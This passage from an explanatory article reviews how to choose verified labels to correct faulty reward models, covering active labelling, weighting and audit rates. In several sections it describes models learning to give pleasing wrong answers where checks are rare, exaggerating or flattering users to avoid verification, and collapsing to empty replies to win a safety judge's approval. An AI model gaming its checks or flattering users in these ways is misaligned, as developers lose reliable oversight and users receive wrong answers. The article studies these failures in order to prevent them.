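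Combining random and model-guided labelling can still fail when errors are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraud among 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. They labelled 2.5% of the payments and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true share in 95% of repetitions. The intervals contained it 92% of the time with random labelling, but only 63% to 82% of the time with three methods that let a model guide the choice and gave random labelling half the weight.

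The model had put the chance of fraud below 1% for 39 of the fraudulent payments, and the researchers suspect these caused much of the trouble. A sample that misses all of them gives an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is. An approval reward could produce the same pattern if it confidently scored a few persuasive wrong answers as correct.

### Fitting a correction to chosen labels

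An average shows how far approval is off overall, but a correction also has to learn which answers it is off for. Chosen labels can distort what the correction learns, depending on how flexible it is. Suppose that in the earlier regression example, users state no belief for 90% of answers, the other 10% echo a stated belief, and raters approve of half the answers in each group. A regression with a single weight on approval would learn a weight of 2.57 from random labels, but 1.35 if the developer took half the labels from each group. Weighting each label by the inverse of the probability that its answer was labelled restores 2.57.

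The regression with the product term learns 3.0 for one group and 0.2 for the other whether labels are drawn at random or chosen by group, because it fits each group separately. Choosing labels by group therefore distorts a correction that lacks the right feature, but not one that already distinguishes the groups, and a developer can't always tell which they have.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found a similar difference between simple and flexible models. They derived weights for a developer who labels examples one at a time from a fixed pool, without repeats. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an example with twice the average chance of selection gets about half the average weight. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, the chosen labels gave a misleading line without the weights, but with them a few labels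 gave nearly the same line as labelling the whole pool.

They also trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify small images of digits and clothing. The weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss and sometimes reduced its noise, but the networks trained with them were no better and often slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active labelling tends to pick hard examples, which makes the loss too high. Removing only the second bias leaves nothing to offset the first. The two biases were of similar size and opposite sign in the digit experiments, as this explanation requires. Linear regression has little room to overfit, so the weights helped there.

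These networks were far smaller than current reward models. The explanation may still apply, since a large reward model can easily overfit a few hundred verified labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights to measure a finished model, which can no longer overfit the labels. A developer could therefore fit a correction to unweighted labels and test it on separate, weighted ones.

### Using the estimate as a reward

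The weighted estimator can also supply the reward for each answer during training. Suppose the predicted outcome is 0.9 and the developer checks 5% of answers at random. An unchecked answer gets 0.9. A checked answer gets 0.9 plus 20 times the prediction's error, which comes to 2.9 if the answer is correct and −17.1 if it is wrong. On average, correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, even though the predicted outcome was the same for all of them.

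*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) used a reward of this kind to train a language model on arithmetic, with a reward model that the language model could exploit. Training on the reward model alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%. Verifying 5% of responses raised it to 98%, the same as verifying all of them. Arithmetic is a favourable case because checks are reliable and training can average out the noise over very many answers. With only 200 expert labels, a few rewards of −17 could dominate the run.

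*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer checks. It audits only answers that an automatic checker has already accepted, each with the same probability, and divides the number of errors found by that probability to estimate how many accepted answers are wrong. This is enough if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but checkers of mathematical answers often do, and these audits cannot detect those errors.

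### Checks that training learns to avoid

When a developer only wants to measure a model, the choice of labels doesn't affect its answers. During training it does, because the results of the checks feed into the reward. Suppose a pleasing wrong answer earns 1 point more than an honest one if nobody checks it, and 9 points less if somebody does. If the developer checks a share q of such answers, the average advantage of the wrong answer is

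(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever q is below 10%. Suppose half the answers are factual and half give advice, and the developer can check 12% of them. If the checks are spread evenly, a pleasing wrong answer loses an average of 0.2 points in both categories. If only factual answers are checked, it loses an average of 1.4 points on those but gains 1 point on advice. At β = 5, training would then multiply the odds of pleasing but wrong advice by about 148.

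This can happen without the model knowing the checking rule or intending anything. Training favours whichever answers earn more reward on average, and when the model gives advice, those are now the pleasing wrong ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, for a simplified form of a common training method. For each wrong answer that passes a low-effort check, the average update depends only on the chance of an audit multiplied by the resulting change in reward.

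To prevent this, every category must be checked often enough that errors lose points on average, but the rates needn't be equal. The rate needed depends on what an error gains when unchecked. If it gains 3 points and still loses 9 when checked, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. A single random rate of 12% would deter errors with the 10% threshold but encourage those with the 25% threshold, which is a reason to add checks where pleasing errors gain the most.

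Alternatively, the developer can increase the penalty where checks are rarer. Wang's reward does this automatically because it divides by the labelling probability, which gives wrong answers an average reward of 0 whenever that probability is above zero. Even if checking is uneven, wrong answers can earn a positive average reward only in categories that are never checked. The drawback is noise, and in the experiments by Li and colleagues, unbiased corrections of this general kind ended with lower accuracy than targeted audits.

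### Would equal checking make a model honest?

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, present a mathematical model in which it would not. A user who already has some idea of the answer asks an AI for an estimate. The AI is less precise on this topic than the company has advertised, but the user doesn't know whether it is as precise as advertised. The company decides in advance how the AI should turn its own best estimate into an answer. It wants the user, after the answer and any check, to be as confident as possible that the AI is as precise as advertised.

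In this setting, the company gains nothing directly when its model agrees with the user, and without checks it does best by exaggerating. A precise model relies more on its own evidence and less on what people already believe, so its honest answers vary more widely around the user's expectation. A less precise model can look like a precise one by moving its answers further from that expectation. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the exaggeration shrinks but never disappears.

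In Cheng and Reshidi's plotted example, the advertised model puts a weight of 0.97 on its evidence and the actual model puts a weight of 0.3. Suppose the user expects 100 and the actual model's best estimate is 110. By their formulas, the company would have the actual model report 118 if the user never checks, 111.9 if the user checks a quarter of all answers, and 110.6 if the user checks every answer.

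The user may instead check surprising answers more often. Answers close to the user's own view are then checked less often, so the company can gain by moving the model's reports towards that view. In one such case, the checking rate rises from zero for an answer the user expected to nearly a quarter for a very surprising one, and the company's best policy moves about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user's view. Checking all answers at the same rate removes this flattery but leads to exaggeration instead. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

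That conclusion depends on the company's aim. The mathematical model has no penalty for errors themselves, and a check matters only as evidence of how good the AI model is. A developer who trains with penalties can choose a different objective, such as penalising each checked answer by its squared distance from the truth. If every answer is equally likely to be checked, the average penalty is smallest when the AI model reports its best estimate, and exaggerating increases it. The user in the mathematical model also knows the company's reporting policy and draws conclusions from it, which a training reward doesn't do. The user's checking rule is fixed too, whereas a developer can change the checks once the AI model starts giving answers that avoid them.

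The flattery result doesn't depend on these assumptions in the same way. As the advertised precision approaches perfection, the company's task becomes minimising the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error the check would reveal. A developer who penalises squared error only on checked answers sets the same task.

In a simpler case with two possible answers, suppose the developer checks half the answers that contradict the user but only 5% of those that agree, and that a wrong answer loses 9 points when checked. On questions where the user is wrong 70% of the time, contradicting the user loses 0.5 × 0.3 × 9, or 1.35 points on average. Agreeing loses 0.05 × 0.7 × 9, or about 0.3 points, so training would favour agreement even though it is usually wrong. If the developer checked both kinds of answer at the same rate, or divided each penalty by the probability of checking that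 kind of answer, agreeing would lose more than twice as many points as contradicting.

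## When do deliberately chosen labels repair the reward better than random ones?

Random labels can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, but they are an expensive way to repair it. In the earlier count, a rare kind of answer made up 1% of the total, so only about 250 of the 25,000 random labels went to it. A developer who could recognise that kind of answer would need only about 250 labels, which would cut the cost of expert reviews from more than $2 million to about $21,500.

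The developer doesn't have to recognise the rare kind perfectly. If one chosen answer in five belongs to it, the estimate takes 1,250 labels. In general,

saving = share of the rare kind among chosen answers / share of the rare kind among all answers

which here is 20% / 1%, or 20-fold. The formula also limits what choosing can achieve. If the troublesome kind makes up a third of all answers, even a perfect rule saves only a factor of three. And the chosen answers have to be typical of their kind, which many selection rules don't ensure.

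### What each rule misses

The most common rule is to label the answers whose predicted chance of being correct, p, is closest to 50%. In a logistic regression, these labels add the most to the precision of the weights, because each label's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

But the developer doesn't know p and has to use the model's estimate, so confident errors cause trouble here as they did in measurement. Suppose a correction gives persuasive answers a 99% chance of being correct when only 45% of them are. The rule then puts them last in the queue, although checking five would reveal at least one mistake 98% of the time.

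Other rules search elsewhere and miss other things.

| Rule | Answers it selects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Estimated chance of being correct near 50% | Confident errors |
| Disagreement | Several reward models give different scores | Errors that the models share |
| Convincing wrong answers | High reward, but a cheap check says wrong | Good answers with low rewards; errors that pass the check |
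| Conflict | High reward but unlikely under the base model, or the reverse | Errors that both favour |
| Distance | Confident answers to questions unlike any verified ones | Errors on familiar questions |

Envelope sampling, described earlier, doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### When a cheap check finds the mistakes

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used convincing wrong answers to train a reward model for mathematics. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model learned to predict the marks. It scored a solution by estimating the probability that every step was right. The team already knew the final answers to the problems, so a program could pick out the solutions that ended wrongly. They sent labellers the wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highest. The reward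 model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, and the labellers' marks showed which.

The team measured the benefit by training small reward models on labels from a large reward model instead of human labellers. They trained a selector on one solution per problem, then used it to rank 1,000 solutions to each problem by how convincing they were. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-ranked wrong ones and 20% were the highest-ranked of the rest. The team then tested how often each small reward model could pick a correct solution out of 500. From the slopes of the fitted lines, they estimated that labelling chosen solutions was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones, so 100 chosen solutions were as useful for training as about 260 random ones.

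That comparison used no human labels, and the team never repeated it at full scale. They also tried retraining the selector as labels came in. This did not improve the reward models in the small-scale tests, though the team had expected it to help, and the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't find.

The rule lowered the share of labelled solutions that ended in the right answer from 85% in the first phase of human labelling, before the team adopted it, to 13% in the second. The drop did little harm because even a wrong solution contains many right steps, and 74% of the steps in the second phase were correct.

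A correction fitted to whole answers lacks this protection. Suppose a developer labels approved wrong answers ten times as often as approved right ones, and chooses disapproved answers to label at random. By the earlier selection formula for missing outcomes, the fitted weight on approval is too low by log 10, or 2.3. Where raters are reliable, the weight would fall from 3.0 to 0.7, and the correction would discount approval almost everywhere. The inverse-probability weights described earlier would prevent this.

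The method also needs a verdict on every candidate answer before anyone chooses which ones to label. That suits a developer who has unit tests or answer keys and wants to decide which answers an expert should review. If the expert's review is the only check, nobody knows which convincing answers are wrong until the expert has reviewed them.

### When the model's own doubts guide the choice

Without an easy check, developers usually choose which examples to label using some measure of uncertainty. Mallen and Belrose tried this in their experiment with weak and good labels, buying good ones for the examples where the model's prediction was closest to 50%. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, averaged over three runs that typically differed by a point or two. It made no difference at the other budgets.

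That is partly because at most of the other budgets the best plan bought only one kind of label. A plan with only weak labels had no good labels to allocate, and a plan with only good labels had no first stage of training to supply the uncertainties. At some budgets, the simpler change of putting two examples with weak labels into the prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller comparison, using labels close to verified outcomes. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 compared 300 pairs of answers while able to see the correct answer, and the model then trained on the results. One selection rule used the unpredictability of the model's answers, and the other also used how unsure the model was about which answer was better. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

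| Model and task | Random | Uncertain answers | Uncertain answers and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 34.6% | 36.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 12.1% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6% | 10.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 70.9% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1% | 47.8% | 52.5% |

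The combined rule gained five to eight points in physics and very little in competition mathematics. It gained five points in school mathematics for the weaker model and one for the stronger, which was already right nearly every time.

Xu and colleagues also tried to catch confident errors. Their method draws eight answers to each question and treats the most frequent one as probably right. It spends part of the labeling budget on questions where the answers vary most. The rest goes to questions where the answers agree but the model's internal activations are far from those on questions it has been verified to answer correctly. With Llama3-8B in the last round, 83% to 87% of the labels chosen by this distance rule overturned the model's preference. Choosing the least consistent answers from the same group instead gave 70% to 74%. So a rule can find errors the model makes confidently, at least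 when the model is wrong because the question is unfamiliar. The distance rule would probably miss a sycophantic answer to a familiar question.

The full method beat every rule in the table, scoring 43.6% on school mathematics with Llama3-8B. But it also trained on the model's own labels and on new questions the model wrote. With the chosen labels alone, it scored 36.4%, less than two points higher than with labels chosen at random.

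### Which labels would change the training most?

A label can correct an error without affecting training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from a method that needs no true labels. The model answers each question several times and earns a reward for answers that match the majority. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as training reinforced wrong majority answers. The researchers asked which questions would be most worth labeling with the true answer.

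This kind of training turns the rewards for one question into advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value as the distance between the advantages it would produce and those the majority vote produces.

| The model's eight answers | Value of the label |
|---|---|
| 5 "Venus", 3 "Mercury" | 0 |
| 5 "Mercury", 3 "Venus" | 5.7 |
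| 5 "Mercury", 3 "Mars" | 2.8 |
| 8 "Mercury" | 0 |

The label matters most when some attempts are right but a wrong answer is more common. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the label scores zero, because the attempts earn equal rewards with or without it and the method learns only from differences in reward. A separately fitted correction could learn a lot from that label, so a rule designed to speed up training isn't necessarily good at finding faults in a reward.

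When the researchers used the true answers to calculate these values in advance, labelling the questions with the highest values gave the largest improvement. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random or by rules based on the pattern of responses. In practice, nobody can calculate the values before getting the labels, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to predict the values. With true labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently did better than training with no true labels, and its results were much closer to those of training with all of them.

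### Conflict between the reward and the base model

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for faults by comparing the reward with the base model. For several answers to one prompt, they calculate

conflict = | z(reward) − z(log-probability under the base model) |

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. An answer 1.5 above average in reward and 1.5 below in log-probability has a conflict of 3. The method asks for labels on prompts where the average conflict is high and the two rankings of the answers disagree.

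In the safety experiment, the base model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on seven categories of harm. The reward model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on eight. The two sets had only one category in common. A second experiment used helpfulness data. A stronger reward model supplied the new labels and scored the results. The comparison below uses the strictest conflict threshold.

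| New labels | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random, same number | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

The differences were similar with GPT-4o as the labeller. Liu and colleagues found that results improved as they raised the threshold, even though fewer answers qualified for a label, and they credit the selection. But when they labelled equally few randomly chosen answers, those results improved too, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety. Better selection can't explain that, so something else about the smaller sets must have helped.

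A more basic limit is the assumption that an answer is safe when the base model and the reward agree on it. Suppose the base model often agrees with users who wrongly say that Mercury is the hottest planet, and the reward favours that answer too. The conflict is then near zero, so nobody checks the answer. Conflict can also be high without any error, because the log-probability of a whole answer falls with its length, and a long answer with a high reward can therefore be flagged when nothing is wrong with it.

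### Buying preferences instead of checks

Most experiments on active labelling collect more preferences, usually from an AI judge. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answered each prompt, and a rule picked two of the answers for the judge to compare. A set of small networks predicted each answer's reward. The average of their predictions served as the estimate, and the spread measured the uncertainty. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

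| Pair selected | Language model's gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large model's answer against a small model's, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team considers a difference meaningful if it is at least 0.8 points in the first column or 2 points in the second. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random for the language model, and no better for the reward model.

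The method in the last row assumed the larger model's answer was better, without asking a judge, and the language model still gained the most. This suggests that the savings came from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, and that the judge's verdict added little. Such pairs are unlikely to expose a faulty reward. If the reward model scores one answer 3 points higher than the other, it already predicts a 95% chance that the judge will prefer it.

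The two columns also show that the best data for a reward model may not be the best for a language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a limit on how many labels its selection method needs to learn a reward, but does not establish how much a better reward improves the finished language model.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found much less reason to choose labels deliberately. They used DPO too, but drew all the candidate answers from the model being trained, updating it as they went. Their active rule kept the prompts where the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one, a safety specialist (Beaver)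 and three versions of GPT-5. The same judge supplied the labels and decided how often the trained model's answers beat the original's.

Choosing labels at random gave a higher win rate than choosing them actively in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model won 54.7% of comparisons after random choice and 49.0% after active choice. One cycle of selection and training took 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with active choice.

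The active rule did better at avoiding collapse, which the researchers measured as a loss of accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

| Task, judge and model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

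Oh and colleagues emphasise the benefit for Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. Of the 27 combinations, six had an average loss above nine points with random choice, compared with three with active choice. Each average covers three runs that differed by 14 to 19 points. One bad failure in three runs would produce that spread, so the whole advantage may result from a few runs. The study also tested only one rule for choosing labels actively.

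### Why do the results differ?

The labels in these experiments record different things. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate with the safety judge rose from 50% to over 70%, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. A selection rule can find pairs on which a judge's verdict is hard to predict, but it can't identify the ones the judge gets wrong. The study and the sixfold saving in *ActiveUltraFeedback* are therefore little evidence on whether the answers an expert verifies should be chosen deliberately or at random.

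Choosing which examples to label takes three minutes of computing per cycle. That is a lot when an AI judge's verdict costs almost nothing, but it hardly matters when each verified label takes an expert an hour or more.

The frequency of errors also matters. Sparse random checks were enough in Wang's arithmetic experiment, where training on the faulty reward alone made most answers wrong. Random checks soon catch errors that common. In Xu and colleagues' results on school mathematics, the model was right 94% of the time, which left little to gain from any labels.

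How often an error appears depends on which model writes the candidates. In the earlier example, training raised bad answers from 1% of the output to 60%. A perfect rule for choosing which answers to label could cut the labels needed to find a given number of bad answers by a factor of 100 for the base model, but by only 1.7 for the trained model, because a random sample of its answers already contains many bad ones. Choosing labels deliberately therefore helps most before training has made the error common. A developer whose outcomes take weeks to arrive can't easily wait to find the error with random labels afterwards.

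Drawing candidates from the current model also leaves less to choose between, because one model's answers to the same prompt tend to be more alike than answers from thirty different models, which vary widely in quality. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's answers are already so relevant to training that a random pair is nearly as useful as a chosen one.

Selection methods also rely on different information. Lightman and colleagues had the answer key, so they could be nearly certain that a chosen solution contained a mistake. Mallen and Belrose had only the uncertainty of a model trained on weak labels. Suppose half the answers of the rare kind are hesitant and half are confident, and a rule based on uncertainty finds only the hesitant ones. The developer then gets a precise weight for that half. If raters approve of confident wrong answers more readily, the same weight will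 be wrong for the other half, and the developer can't detect the error from the chosen labels.

### Choosing more labels from biased raters

If the labels are biased, collecting more of them can make a model worse while its test results improve. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) demonstrated this with small classifiers. One used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for something like their economic contribution. To simulate the truth, the researchers changed some women's labels from "no" to "yes" until the same share of women and men had a "yes". The classifier trained only on the original labels, starting with ten and acquiring up to 200.

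The selection rule favoured people whose labels would reduce both uncertainty and the measured difference between the sexes. Judged by the original labels, the classifier was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels accumulated, so a developer with only those labels would have thought the method was working. But the classifier was less accurate for women when judged by the simulated truth, and that gap widened.

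A second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts, each marked as offensive or not by about ten crowd workers. To create a worst case, the researchers kept the label from whichever worker was most biased against African American English. They then chose posts by uncertainty sampling. The measured difference in accuracy between dialects shrank towards zero, but the difference grew when measured with more careful labels.

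All five selection rules in the study, including random choice, showed a similar pattern, so biased labels were enough to cause the harm. But some active rules add another problem, because they direct new labels to whichever group the classifier seems to serve worst. If the bias makes the wrong group look worst served, that group gets the new labels.

The same could happen with approval. Suppose raters approve of nearly every answer that echoes the user, so a reward model predicts their verdicts on these answers 95% of the time, but only 80% of the time on plain factual answers. A rule that collects more approvals where predictions are worst would choose the factual answers, where approval is already a good guide to correctness. The echoing answers would seem to need no more labels. Yet even a few dozen verified labels on them would show that approval is a poor guide there, since fewer than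 half of the approved ones were correct in the earlier example.
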